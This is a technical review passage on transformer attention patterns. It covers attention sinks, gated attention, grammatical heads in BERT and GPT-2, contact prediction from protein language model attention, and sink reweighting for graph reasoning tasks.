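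Two conditions exclude these alternatives and leave BOS as the only option. First, copying must require every direction present in the input, counted across all the copying tokens, so W can't erase any ordinary token. Second, the vectors in each text must either be linearly independent or all lie on one side of some plane through the origin. Vectors on one side of a plane can't average to zero. For example, any average of (4, 1) and (1, 3) has two positive coordinates.

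The conditions appear realistic for the middle layers of GPT-2, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma-7B. In these layers, the BOS vector points away from every other token's vector, which puts the others on one side, and the value matrices lose few directions. The converse, that a sink switches the head off, depends on BOS having a value vector of exactly zero. The proof also assumes that training has found the best possible solution. The equivalence is therefore approximate in real models, and it fails where a sink has a substantial value vector.

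Both switches occur in trained models. The table gives the share of heads that show each pattern. The GPT-2 figure for the main diagonal comes from GPT-2 medium.

| Pattern | Minimum share of attention | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main diagonal | 40% | 6% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| First token and previous token | 60% together, with at least 10% on each | 16% | 13% | 21% |

The 0.6% in Llama is only about six heads. Cheng and colleagues, with their lower threshold, counted roughly ten times as many in the closely related Llama3-8B. Still, those six are more than a tenth of the heads in Llama that are not sinks, so over nine in ten of the model's heads are sinks by the 40% threshold.

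A hard switch should produce the combined pattern on an attention map. Some tokens attend to the previous token and receive information from it, while others attend to the sink and receive almost nothing.

### Why a sink costs less than a diagonal

Training usually penalises large weights, so a model tends to favour the solution that needs the smallest ones. Súkeník and colleagues compared the cost of the two patterns, starting with BOS and T other tokens whose vectors are all at right angles. If κ sets the size of the scores, the smallest costs of the combined query–key matrix are

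```
sink:            κ · √(T + 1)
main diagonal:   κ · (T + 1)
```

For 99 tokens after BOS, the sink requires 10κ and the diagonal 100κ. The sink requires less because all the tokens attend most to the same key, whereas the diagonal needs each token to attend most to its own key.

The diagonal is even harder to produce when tokens resemble one another. Suppose each token's score with itself is 1, and its score with a neighbour is the cosine similarity of the two. To give the token a lead of 4.6 over its neighbour, the head must multiply its scores by 4.6 if the cosine is 0, and by 460 if it is 0.99.

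Real texts often have more tokens than the model has dimensions, so their vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. For a copying task with a more compact set of position vectors, the researchers proved that the cost of a sink can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T, while the cost of a diagonal grows in proportion to T. When they trained single-block models on this task, the cost beyond 100 tokens grew roughly as T^0.09 for sinks and T^0.94 for diagonals.

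The diagonal's one advantage is that the vector a token adds to itself may be useful. With a sink, the feed-forward block needs extra weights to supply this update. If the update is harmful, the sink is preferable regardless of how many weights each option needs. The proofs therefore identify conditions under which a sink needs fewer weights, not a rule for every head. They also cover only a single block with absolute position vectors. The researchers sketch an extension to RoPE, which Llama and Gemma use, but have not proved the weight comparison there.

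### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks can't be done with softmax attention unless a sink forms. In the task, one token is a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far, leaving out BOS but including the trigger. At every other position, it must output zero. Here is a four-token example:

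| Token | Vector | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| BOS | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | zero |
| Ordinary | (0, 0, 1, 0.5, −0.2) | zero |
| Trigger | (0, 1, 0, 0.1, 0.6) | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
| Ordinary | (0, 0, 1, −0.4, 0.3) | zero |

The first three numbers mark the token's type, and the rest are random content drawn independently from a continuous distribution. Under the theorem, as a one-layer model's worst error over all inputs approaches zero, its attention to BOS must approach one at every position except the trigger, for nearly all inputs.

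The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an ordinary token gives a fixed share of its attention to other ordinary tokens but still outputs almost zero. Then the value matrix must map those other tokens almost to zero. But the model needs their content to compute the average at the trigger, and it can't recover that content afterward.

For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink for at least one ordinary token. Ran-Milo also constructed a model with ReLU attention that solves the task perfectly without attending to BOS. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to one, so a head can give every token a weight of zero. In experiments with 16-token sequences, softmax models developed sinks and ReLU models did not. One head in a softmax model with four layers of four heads had no sink, which the theorem allows.

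Súkeník and colleagues object to the proof's assumption that any pair of token vectors that can occur at two positions can also occur at positions 2 and 3. In a real model, the vectors contain information about position, so a pair from the middle of a long text may never appear at the start.

They offer a different proof for the one-layer case. In every token except BOS, the second and third numbers add up to one, so in any mixture of tokens they add up to the share of attention that does not go to BOS. The mixture can therefore be zero only if all the attention goes to BOS. The value matrix can't map a nonzero mixture to zero, because the outputs at triggers need every direction. This proof answers the objection about positions, but it relies on the conditions from the earlier section on switches.

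Both proofs support the idea that softmax causes sinks in heads that must copy content at some tokens and output nothing at the rest. The apostrophe head seems to fit that description, but neither proof shows how many heads do. Both proofs also cover only single-head layers. In a layer with several heads, one head's output could in principle cancel another's.

### Sinks that add information

A vertical line can also mean that many tokens receive the same useful vector. Fesser and colleagues call this broadcasting, and they call the off switch an adaptive NOP, after the computer instruction that does nothing. The two attention maps look alike, but a broadcasting sink has a value vector of ordinary length and adds nearly the same vector to every token, so the output matrix has a rank close to one.

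They found both kinds in DINOv2, a family of image models from Meta. In the largest model, one group of sinks was mainly in the early and middle layers and had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Another group, in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and outputs with a rank near one.

The team then changed the sinks' value vectors. Zeroing them made little difference for the NOP-like sinks, but replacing them with ordinary value vectors disrupted the model. For the broadcasting sinks, removing the contribution mattered. Substituting another sink's value vector did less harm than substituting an ordinary token's, so some of what these sinks broadcast may be interchangeable.

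These results don't carry over directly to language models. In an image model, every token can attend to every other, so a sink can collect information from the whole image before broadcasting it. Under a causal mask, the first token's value vector can't contain anything about the rest of the text, and if that token is always BOS, the vector is the same for every prompt. A sink later in the text can collect information from the tokens before it.

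Even a constant vector can be useful. According to Súkeník and colleagues' review of earlier work, Stephen Zhang, Khan and Papyan propose that sinks tag tokens by giving all the tokens that attend to them a shared vector, which lets later layers treat those tokens as a group. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová showed that small models sometimes need a sink for counting. If a head divides its attention evenly across BOS and n copies of a word, BOS gets 1/(n + 1) of it, so the output depends on n. Without BOS, averaging identical copies would give the same output for any n. Ruscio and colleagues suggest that sinks act as fixed reference points for the other tokens' vectors.

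These accounts can all be right about different heads. Gu and colleagues found short value vectors at the first token, which favours the off switch as the usual explanation in language models. But a short vector isn't necessarily zero, and a later layer could still detect a small tag.

### What happens when models don't need sinks

If sinks are off switches, models with another way to switch heads off should have fewer of them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested such a design. They multiply each head's output by a gate:

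```
gated output = attention output × sigmoid(x · W_gate)
```

Here x is the attending token's vector, W_gate is learned, and the sigmoid function gives a number between zero and one. A gate near zero switches the head off regardless of which tokens it attends to.

The gates almost eliminated the sinks. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in layer 21 it fell from 83% to 4%. Performance also improved, as the table shows for a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

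| Design | Parameters added | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | None | 6.026 | 58.79 | 52.92 |
| More query heads | 201 million | 5.953 | 58.45 | 53.30 |
| One gate per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 60.05 | 54.44 |
| One gate per number in each head's output | 201 million | 5.761 | 60.82 | 55.27 |

Extra parameters can't account for the gains, since adding one gate per head did better than adding 201 million parameters in query heads. On RULER, a benchmark for long prompts, gated models scored over 10 points higher when tested beyond their training length. These gains don't show that sinks were harmful, because gates also add a non-linear step between the value and output matrices, which Qiu and colleagues consider a separate reason for the improvement.

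Removing the requirement that attention weights sum to one also suppresses sinks. Gu and colleagues found no sinks in models of up to a billion parameters that used sigmoid attention, which computes each weight independently of the others. Li and colleagues also suppressed sinks with sigmoid attention.

Li and colleagues tested a second design that is harder to interpret. They kept softmax but rescaled each head's output to a common size, which suppressed sinks and made training faster. They think this works because it removes the difference in variance between the first token and the rest. But rescaling would also prevent heads from switching off, because it enlarges small outputs again. Either way, these models evidently learned well without using sinks to switch heads off.

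Fesser and colleagues report that gating in image models eliminated the NOP-like sinks they could detect but increased the number of broadcasting sinks. Adding registers, which are spare tokens with no image content, moved both kinds of sink to the registers.

Weakening sinks in an existing model may also help slightly. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues masked some of the dimensions that feed the extreme values into attention. The model's scores on five benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 0.9 points without further training. They concluded that sinks are useful but can be stronger than necessary.

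### Reading the two lines as information about the input

A vertical line at the first token in a causal model's attention map reveals very little about the input, because it appears whatever the text is about. The gaps in the line are more informative. In the apostrophe head, they mark the tokens that follow an apostrophe. Ran-Milo cites a head in Llama-2-7B, studied by Guo and colleagues, that shows varied patterns when the input is program code but attends to the first token when it is Wikipedia text. In this head, the line indicates the kind of text but not how any two tokens are related.

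A bright column later in the sequence may mark either a sink or a token that has collected information from the text before it. The norm of the token's value vector helps distinguish the two. In a graph prompt, the token may be padding.

The main diagonal can't represent a link between two different tokens. If a researcher compares an attention map with an adjacency matrix that counts every node as linked to itself, a head that attends along the main diagonal will match all of these self-links without capturing any edge between different nodes.

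Sinks can also distort the rest of the map. If a token gives BOS 0.96 of its attention and the previous token 0.03, the head is almost off. Deleting the BOS column and rescaling the row would raise the previous token's weight to 0.75, making a faint sub-diagonal look bright. In a gated model, a head may show a clear pattern even though its gate is nearly closed.

Off-centre diagonals transfer information, so the off-switch explanation doesn't cover them. But many belong to heads that switch between the previous token and the sink. A head that attends fully to the previous token at a third of positions and to the sink elsewhere has a slash score of about 0.33 at offset 1, the same as a head that gives the previous token a third of its attention everywhere. Only the individual rows of the attention map show that the first head responds to particular tokens.

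## The view that attention recovers structure: grammar and proteins

An attention head that is inactive at most tokens can still follow a real link at the others. In one BERT head, direct objects attend to their verbs, while most words that are not nouns attend to the separator token that marks the end of a text. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reported several such heads, which were early evidence that attention can recover structure. Some grammatical heads find links that token order alone would miss, and heads in protein models do so more convincingly.

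### Grammatical heads and the fixed-offset rule

Clark and colleagues tested all 144 heads of BERT-base on newspaper sentences with grammatical annotations that link each word to the word it depends on. They treated each head as a simple classifier whose prediction for any word was the other word that received the most attention from it.

Their positional baseline was a fixed-offset rule, which always picks the word at a set distance, using the best distance for each relation. For the object of a verb, the rule picks the word two places back, which is right for "chased a cat" but wrong for "chased a small cat". The last column below shows how much lower the best head's error rate was than the rule's.

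| Relation | Best head | Fixed-offset rule | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article and noun ("the dog") | 94.3% | 51.7% | 88% |
| Verb and direct object | 86.8% | 40.0% | 78% |
| Passive auxiliary and verb ("was chased") | 82.5% | 40.5% | 71% |
| Possessor and noun ("dog's tail") | 80.5% | 47.7% | 63% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% | 64% |
| Verb and subject | 58.5% | 45.5% | 24% |
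| Adjective and noun | 75.6% | 68.3% | 23% |
| Preposition and the word it modifies | 66.7% | 61.8% | 13% |
| Noun and noun ("stock market") | 70.4% | 70.2% | 1% |
| Verb and particle ("gave up") | 99.1% | 91.4% | 90% |

The best head for direct objects was right more than twice as often as the rule. For pairs of nouns, the best head was barely more accurate than the rule, which already does well because the two words are usually neighbours. The gap in percentage points can mislead, since the best head for particles gained fewer than eight points over the rule but made only about a tenth as many errors.

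An attention head can look positional on one relation and grammatical on another. The tenth head in layer 4 is the best match for noun pairs, adjectives and passive auxiliaries, and for all three the best rule based on position alone is to pick the next word. The head scores 82.5% on passive auxiliaries, compared with 40.5% for that rule, but its score on noun pairs would suggest that it simply attends to the next word.

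No single head covers all of grammar. The best one found 34.5% of grammatical links, compared with 26.3% for always picking the next word. When Clark and colleagues trained a classifier to combine all the heads with information about the words, it found the right link for 77% of words, well above a classifier given only the words and their distance apart. One head also connected mentions of the same person or thing, such as a pronoun and an earlier name, with 65% accuracy, while picking the nearest other mention was right 27% of the time.

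### The same test in other models

Choosing the best of many heads could produce a high score by luck. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) checked for this in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* by including a BERT model with random weights. They tested all 384 heads each in BERT-large and RoBERTa, which has the same design but was trained longer on more text. They counted a guess as correct if it linked the right two words, regardless of which word attended to the other.

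| Relation | BERT | RoBERTa | Fixed-offset rule | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article and noun | 96.3% | 74.4% | 56.7% | 12.6% |
| Verb and direct object | 86.4% | 69.3% | 40.5% | 12.9% |
| Verb and subject | 60.7% | 50.2% | 40.4% | 16.8% |
| Adjective and noun | 84.0% | 79.3% | 78.7% | 11.1% |
| Adverb and the word it modifies | 62.6% | 58.5% | 57.6% | 11.8% |

The random model did far worse than the rule, so luck in choosing heads can't explain the results. RoBERTa's heads matched grammar less closely than BERT's, although RoBERTa performs better on many language tasks. So how well a model's best heads match grammatical links is a poor measure of how much grammar it has learned.

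Htut and colleagues also built a complete tree for each sentence from a single head's attention. Even when they supplied the correct root word, the trees were only slightly better than those made by linking every word to its neighbour. Some heads specialise in particular relations, but the researchers found none that parses whole sentences.

Translation models gave similar results. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, called a head syntactic if its accuracy was at least 10% higher than the fixed-offset rule's. The table shows results for their English–Russian models, using the better of the two attention directions for each relation.

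| Relation | Standard translation data: head / rule | Film subtitles: head / rule |
|---|---|---|
| Verb and direct object | 78% / 41% | 84% / 46% |
| Verb and subject | 52% / 35% | 77% / 45% |
| Adjective and noun | 82% / 72% | 81% / 80% |
| Adverb and verb | 52% / 46% | 42% / 33% |

All three studies found heads that beat the rule by a wide margin on direct objects, whose distance from the verb varies. Adjectives usually stand right before their nouns, so a head can do little better than the rule. One weakness of the translation study is that its grammatical labels came from an automatic parser, so its scores measure agreement with a program that makes mistakes.

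Mareček and Rosa looked for phrases instead of links between words. They kept only the largest weight in each row and treated each vertical bar of their balustrades as a possible phrase. An algorithm that used no grammatical information then combined the strongest candidates into a tree. The trees' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 32.8% for English, compared with 26.8% for the best baseline, and up to 43.6% for German, compared with 34.8%.

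These gains are harder to interpret than those for direct objects. The positional baselines were balanced trees, which repeatedly split each sentence roughly in half. English parse trees branch strongly to the right, as Mareček and Rosa note, so a tree that always branched to the right would have been a stronger baseline.

### Grammar in more recent models

Most current language models have a causal mask, so "dog" can attend back to "The" but "The" can't attend forward to "dog". *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) adapts the test to these models by scoring only attention from the later word in each pair to the earlier one, and choosing the head that recovers the most links for each link type.

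Four of the 144 attention heads in the smallest version of GPT-2 pass Voita and colleagues' test for subjects, in which a head must beat the rule of picking the word just before the verb. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, report mixed evidence on whether these heads drive the model's predictions.

In larger models, a single head can also affect grammar. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reports that one head in layer 14 of Llama 3 8B strongly influences the grammatical structure of a translation. The multilingual model Aya Expanse has a similar head, while in mGPT several heads share this influence. The researchers identified these heads by replacing their activations, not by looking for patterns in attention maps.

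Attention doesn't handle all of grammar, however. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that the units most responsive to agreement, such as between a subject and its verb, were mainly in the feed-forward blocks. Attention was more prominent for links that often span many words, such as the one between "what" and the missing object in "what did the dog chase". Distance also affects how accurately researchers can recover grammatical links from a model's internal vectors, and *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) found that accuracy varied widely between relations.

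Attention patterns can reflect both position encoding and grammar. *Beyond Sequence Order* (2026) tests models whose position encoding includes grammatical information, and compares them with ordinary models on sentences that only the modified model got right. In ModernBERT, which reads in both directions and uses RoPE, attention from verbs to their objects was higher with the modified version in 17 of 20 such sentences. In Transformer-XL, which reads from left to right, it was higher in 11 of 20, which is close to chance.

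A clear diagonal is weak evidence of a grammatical link. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) describes heads in Pythia-1.4B that show a stable diagonal on chains of statements such as "The Alpha is the Bravo". The researchers interpret the diagonal as each name pointing to the one before it. But if every statement has the same form, a head that always attends a fixed number of tokens back would produce the same diagonal.

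### Contacts between distant parts of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, drawn from 20 common kinds, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Two amino acids are in contact if they lie within 8 ångströms (0.8 nanometres) of each other in the folded protein, even if they are hundreds of places apart in the chain. A contact map marks all such pairs, and researchers derive it from laboratory measurements of the protein's structure.

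Protein language models are transformers that process a protein's chain of amino acids as text, with one token per amino acid. Many are trained to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. They receive no information about the folded shape, but the sequences contain evidence of which amino acids are in contact. When one amino acid changes during evolution, its contact partner often must also change to preserve the fold. A model can therefore predict a hidden amino acid better by attending to its partner.

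Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020), in *BERTology Meets Biology*, looked for this pattern in five protein models. They took every pair of amino acids with an attention weight above 0.3 and counted how many were contacts at least six places apart in the chain. In the best head of each model, the share was between 44.5% and 63.2%, compared with 1.3% among all pairs.

This comparison is less demanding than the fixed-offset rule. If contacts are more common at some distances than at others, a head that favours those distances will exceed 1.3% without responding to the particular protein. Vig and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each row, but this destroys positional patterns along with structural ones, so it can't distinguish the two either.

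The same models produce informative vertical lines. Some heads direct about half of their strong attention to binding sites, where the protein attaches to other molecules, although these sites make up only 4.8% of positions. Others focus on one kind of amino acid, and one head gives 98% of its attention to proline. Such a line identifies an amino acid but doesn't show which other amino acid it touches. Researchers have to remove these lines before they can read contacts from the map.

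### How researchers remove the vertical stripes

Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, turned attention into contact predictions in three steps. They first made each map symmetric by combining it with its mirror image across the main diagonal, because contact is mutual and attention need not be. They then applied the average product correction, which biologists already used to remove background effects from other contact predictions:

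```
corrected Fᵢⱼ = Fᵢⱼ − (Fᵢ · Fⱼ) / F
```

Fᵢⱼ is a cell of the symmetric map, Fᵢ is the sum of row i, Fⱼ is the sum of column j, and F is the sum of the whole map. The subtracted term estimates what the cell's value would be if it depended only on the sums of its row and column.

In this example, five amino acids all attend strongly to the third. The first and fifth are in contact and also attend to each other, though a real test would require them to be further apart in the sequence. Adding the attention map to its mirror image across the diagonal gives the middle table.

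```
     attention map           symmetric map             corrected map
     1   2   3   4   5       1   2   3   4   5       1     2     3     4     5
1   .1  .1  .4  .1  .3      .2  .2  .5  .2  .6     −.09  −.06  −.11  −.06   .31
2   .1  .1  .6  .1  .1      .2  .2  .7  .2  .2     −.06  −.03   .16  −.03  −.06
3   .1  .1  .6  .1  .1      .5  .7 1.2  .7  .5     −.11   .16  −.10   .16  −.11
4   .1  .1  .6  .1  .1      .2  .2  .7  .2  .2     −.06  −.03   .16  −.03  −.06
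5   .3  .1  .4  .1  .1      .6  .2  .5  .2  .2      .31  −.06  −.11  −.06  −.09
```

The rows of the symmetric map add up to 1.7, 1.5, 3.6, 1.5 and 1.7, and the whole map adds up to 10. For the contact and for one cell of the stripe, the correction gives

```
amino acids 1 and 5 (contact):  0.6 − (1.7 × 1.7) / 10 = 0.31
amino acids 2 and 3 (stripe):   0.7 − (1.5 × 3.6) / 10 = 0.16
```

Before the correction, the contact is dimmer than the pairs 2–3 and 3–4. Afterwards it is the brightest cell in the map, and the stripe has mostly gone. A trace remains because making the map symmetric turned the column into a cross, which the formula can only approximate. In a map where every row is identical, applying the correction before making the map symmetric would remove the columns exactly.

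The correction barely affects diagonals. If each amino acid in a chain of 200 attends only to the one before it, every row and column of the symmetric map has nearly the same sum, and the correction lowers the line's values only from 1 to about 0.99. To exclude lines that reflect sequence order, the method therefore also ignores pairs that are close together along the chain.

In the third step, a logistic regression combines the corrected maps:

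```
P(contact between i and j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − Σₕ βₕ aₕ,ᵢⱼ))
```

The value aₕ,ᵢⱼ comes from the corrected map of head h, and βₕ is the weight the regression learns for that head. A penalty on large weights pushes many to zero. In ESM-1b, a protein model with 650 million parameters, the regression kept 102 of the 660 heads. The regression receives neither the positions nor the identities of the two amino acids, so it can only weight the patterns the heads already produce.

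### Precision at long range

Rao and colleagues fitted the regression on 20 proteins with known structures and tested it on 14,842 others. For a protein with L amino acids, they ranked all pairs at least 24 positions apart and measured how many of the top L, L/2 and L/5 pairs were real contacts. They compared the results with Gremlin, an established program that searches an alignment of related proteins for positions that change together.

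| Method | Top L | Top L/2 | Top L/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gremlin, same sequences as ESM-1b | 31.3% | 43.1% | 55.5% |
| Gremlin, larger set of sequences | 39.3% | 52.2% | 62.8% |
| ESM-1b, best single head | 29.3% | 38.1% | 50.0% |
| ESM-1b, average of ten heads | 38.5% | 49.4% | 61.1% |
| ESM-1b, regression fitted on one protein | 39.2% | 50.6% | 63.0% |
| ESM-1b, regression fitted on 20 proteins | 41.1% | 53.3% | 66.1% |

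One protein was enough to match Gremlin's better result for the top L pairs, but precision varied with the choice of protein. Over repeated choices, it averaged 35.6%, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points. With 20 proteins, the average was 40.1% and the standard deviation was 0.3 points.

Rao and colleagues also fitted the regression to Gremlin's predictions instead of measured structures, and it still reached 39.9% for the top L pairs. This result and the success of a plain average of ten heads suggest that the attention maps already contained the contacts and that the regression mainly selected the useful heads.

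### Why the protein evidence is stronger

The contact map comes from physical measurements, whereas grammatical links depend partly on conventions. In Clark and colleagues' test, the best head for possessives linked the noun to "'s", while the annotators had linked it to the possessor. The researchers counted the head's link as correct. Contact maps leave less room for such decisions, although they can be incomplete. In one case where ESM-1b's predictions seemed wrong, the model had predicted contacts between two copies of the protein that bind to each other.

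Scoring only long-range contacts also rules out the simplest positional explanation, because it excludes the short-range lines that Cheng and colleagues measured, at offsets of 0 to 4. A head that always attended 30 places back would still be scored, but it would be right only where the protein's fold brought residues 30 places apart into contact.

Rao and colleagues tested the role of distance more directly by inserting extra amino acids into 1,000 proteins. ESM-1b tolerated up to 64 in the middle of the chain before precision fell significantly. An insertion of 64 moves partners on either side of it 64 places further apart, so a head that attends at a fixed offset would miss them. The model also tolerated up to 256 extra amino acids at either end. Adding them at the start shifts every position in the original chain but doesn't change the distances within it.

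### What protein models learn about contacts

High precision may partly reflect the model's training on proteins similar to those in the test. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, used ten proteins to select ten heads in the newer model ESM-2, then averaged the heads' attention maps. The test used 29 proteins published after the model's training data ended and unlike those in the training data. Precision for the top L/2 long-range pairs was 45.9%, about 30 points lower than on an older benchmark. Thorstenson attributes the drop to overlap between the older benchmark and the training data, and partly to the new proteins being harder.

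A method that requires more computation changes each amino acid in turn and measures how the model's predictions change at other positions. It reached 36.9% on the same 29 proteins, still below the 39.6% for the best single attention head. Familiarity therefore inflated earlier scores, but attention still contained information about contacts in unfamiliar proteins.

A model could predict contacts by memorizing which motifs, short stretches of amino acids that recur in many proteins, often touch. It could then mark a contact whenever both motifs in a pair appear, without computing how the whole chain folds. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, argue that ESM-2 predicts contacts this way. They began with a recurring error in which structure predictions showed protein isoforms, variants made from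 the same gene, as structured fragments.

This objection concerns how the model finds contacts, not whether its attention maps contain them. A remembered pair of motifs still links two parts of the chain, and the distance between the motifs can vary. But a head that relies on familiar motifs may miss contacts in a new kind of protein, which would make its map a poor guide to unmeasured structures.

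Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested whether the models rely on the identities of amino acids. They replaced each kind of amino acid with another throughout every sequence, as in a simple substitution cipher. This preserves all the statistics about which positions vary together, so a classical method that uses only those statistics predicts the same contacts, but the protein models' predictions changed. The table shows the share of each model's original top L/2 long-range predictions that survived chemically similar replacements and random ones.

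| Model | Similar replacements | Random replacements |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 (650 million parameters) | 65.5% | 1.5% |
| MSA Transformer | 53.6% | 14.7% |
| AMPLIFY | 41.4% | 5.6% |
| Classical statistics | 100% | 100% |

Most of these predictions came from changing the input and measuring the response. ESM-2's built-in contact predictor, which uses attention maps instead, also kept only 2.8% of its contacts under random replacement. Batra and Keluskar conclude that the models match patterns of particular amino acids and do not simply compute which positions change together.

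Their result also counts against a positional explanation. Replacing the letters leaves every position and distance unchanged, so contacts predicted from position alone would have remained. In slash-dominant heads, by contrast, most of the lines persist when random tokens replace the text.

It is less clear that the test exposes a fault. A model of English would also struggle if every word stood for a different word, even if it had learned much of the grammar. Batra and Keluskar argue that unfamiliarity can't fully explain the result, because the probability that ESM-2 assigned to the sequences stopped falling after about six kinds of amino acid had changed, while the share of surviving contacts kept falling. But once that probability reaches its floor, it may not reflect further disruption.

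The protein results may not carry over to models with a causal mask. In the larger of two such models that Thorstenson tested, the best head reached 19.3% for the top L/2 long-range pairs, compared with 67.8% in ESM-2 on the same proteins. Averaging ten heads lowered the figure to 11.2%. The models differ in other ways too, so the mask may not be the cause of the gap. Still, the strongest evidence that attention recovers structure comes from models that attend in both directions, whereas most language models applied to graphs attend only to earlier tokens.

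## The view that attention recovers structure: links in graph prompts

A language model with a causal mask may still recover links when the prompt lists them. In *SLASH the Sink*, Liu, Lu and colleagues gave models graphs as lists of edges, such as "(0,1) (0,3) (2,3)", and found attention patterns that they interpret as an internal copy of the graph. *Attention Mechanisms Perspective* reached the opposite conclusion about models that receive one token per node and no written edges.

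### The sawtooth pattern

Liu and colleagues first reorder each list to group edges by their first node, the source node. The list "(0,1) (2,3) (0,3)" becomes "(0,1) (0,3) (2,3)". In some middle-layer heads of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, tokens within each group then attend to one another. The causal mask reduces the resulting blocks to triangles, which form a sawtooth pattern along the main diagonal. The attention sink at the first token is much brighter than these triangles.

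To measure the pattern, the researchers compare it with a target matrix. A cell is one if its two tokens belong to edges from the same source node, and zero otherwise. Without the brackets and commas, the target for the example is

```
     0 1 0 3 2 3
0    1 . . . . .
1    1 1 . . . .
0    1 1 1 . . .
3    1 1 1 1 . .
2    . . . . 1 .
3    . . . . 1 1
```

They look for matching heads in two steps. An entropy measure removes heads with very simple maps. For each remaining head, they keep only the largest weights, as many as the target has ones, and fill small gaps between them. The head's concentration score is then

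```
score = (share of target cells filled) × (share of outside cells left empty)
```

### Moving attention away from the sink

Liu and colleagues argue that the sink drowns out this pattern. They split a head's output for token i into three parts:

```
hᵢ = λ·v₀  +  Σ (same group) αᵢⱼvⱼ  +  Σ (all other tokens) αᵢⱼvⱼ
```

Here λ is the attention to the first token and v₀ is that token's value vector. If the third part is negligible, the output is λv₀ + (1 − λ)tᵢ, where tᵢ is a weighted average over the token's group. For two tokens with the same λ, the sink term cancels when one output is subtracted from the other:

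```
‖hₖ − hₗ‖ = (1 − λ) · ‖tₖ − tₗ‖
```

With λ = 0.8, the two outputs are only a fifth as far apart as they would be without the sink. The researchers call this a representation bottleneck. In their account, the sink helps with ordinary text by limiting how much tokens mix, but it suppresses the mixing that graphs require.

The third part may not be negligible. On the cycle task, it received 10.6% of the attention in Llama-3.1-8B and 18.9% in Qwen3-8B. If the sink received 80%, that would leave 9.4% and 1.1% for the group. The contraction also applies only to the head's output, which the layer adds to each token's existing vector, so the tokens can remain distinct.

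The proposed remedy is called SLASH, a name unrelated to slash-dominant heads. It multiplies the attention to the sink by a factor γ between zero and one and shares out the rest in proportion to the existing weights:

```
first token:    α′ᵢ₀ = γ · αᵢ₀
other tokens:   α′ᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ · (1 + (1 − γ)αᵢ₀ / (1 − αᵢ₀))
```

With λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, the sink keeps 0.4 and every other weight grows by a factor of 1 + 0.4/0.2 = 3. Suppose that a token gave 0.12 to its group and 0.08 to everything else:

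| Attention to | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Same group | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| All other tokens | 0.08 | 0.24 |

The distance between two outputs also triples, from 0.2 to 0.6 of its value without a sink. But the group's weight relative to the other tokens stays at three to two, because the rule contains no information about the graph. The researchers use the graph only to choose where to apply the rule. In their main experiments, they apply it to every head in each layer that contains a matching head. They choose γ separately for each model and task by testing up to ten values on a small calibration set and keeping the one that gives the highest accuracy.

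### Results on graph problems

The graph problems come from *GraphWiz* (Chen, Tang and Li, 2024), which introduced a test of nine tasks with 400 graphs each. The table gives accuracy before and after the change. A graph is bipartite if its nodes fall into two sets with links only between the sets.

| Model | Has a cycle? | Two nodes connected? | Bipartite? | Shortest path | All nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
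| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.180 → 0.573 | 0.340 → 0.340 | 0.005 → 0.235 | 0.030 → 0.030 | 0.085 → 0.214 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.660 → 0.680 | 0.730 → 0.797 | 0.235 → 0.547 | 0.018 → 0.015 | 0.282 → 0.352 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.645 → 0.690 | 0.420 → 0.388 | 0.048 → 0.195 | 0.018 → 0.025 | 0.151 → 0.195 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.395 → 0.905 | 0.537 → 0.858 | 0.177 → 0.570 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.174 → 0.367 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.545 → 0.740 | 0.217 → 0.733 | 0.155 → 0.155 | 0.025 → 0.037 | 0.202 → 0.298 |
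| GraphWiz-LLaMA2-7B | 0.874 → 0.891 | 0.814 → 0.806 | 0.854 → 0.854 | 0.231 → 0.231 | 0.642 → 0.639 |
| GraphWiz-LLaMA2-13B | 0.891 → 0.931 | 0.891 → 0.894 | 0.883 → 0.883 | 0.246 → 0.249 | 0.637 → 0.642 |

All five general-purpose models improved on average. The two GraphWiz models, which had been trained on these tasks, changed by half a point or less. Liu and colleagues suggest that training had already aligned these models' attention with the graph.

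Most of the improvement was on yes-or-no questions. Qwen3-8B gained nothing on the four tasks that ask for a path, an ordering or a number. Llama-3.1-8B gained an average of 11.7 points on the five yes-or-no tasks and 1.0 point on the other four. If the change had exposed a usable copy of the graph, shortest-path results would probably have improved more, although those problems also require arithmetic and many steps of reasoning.

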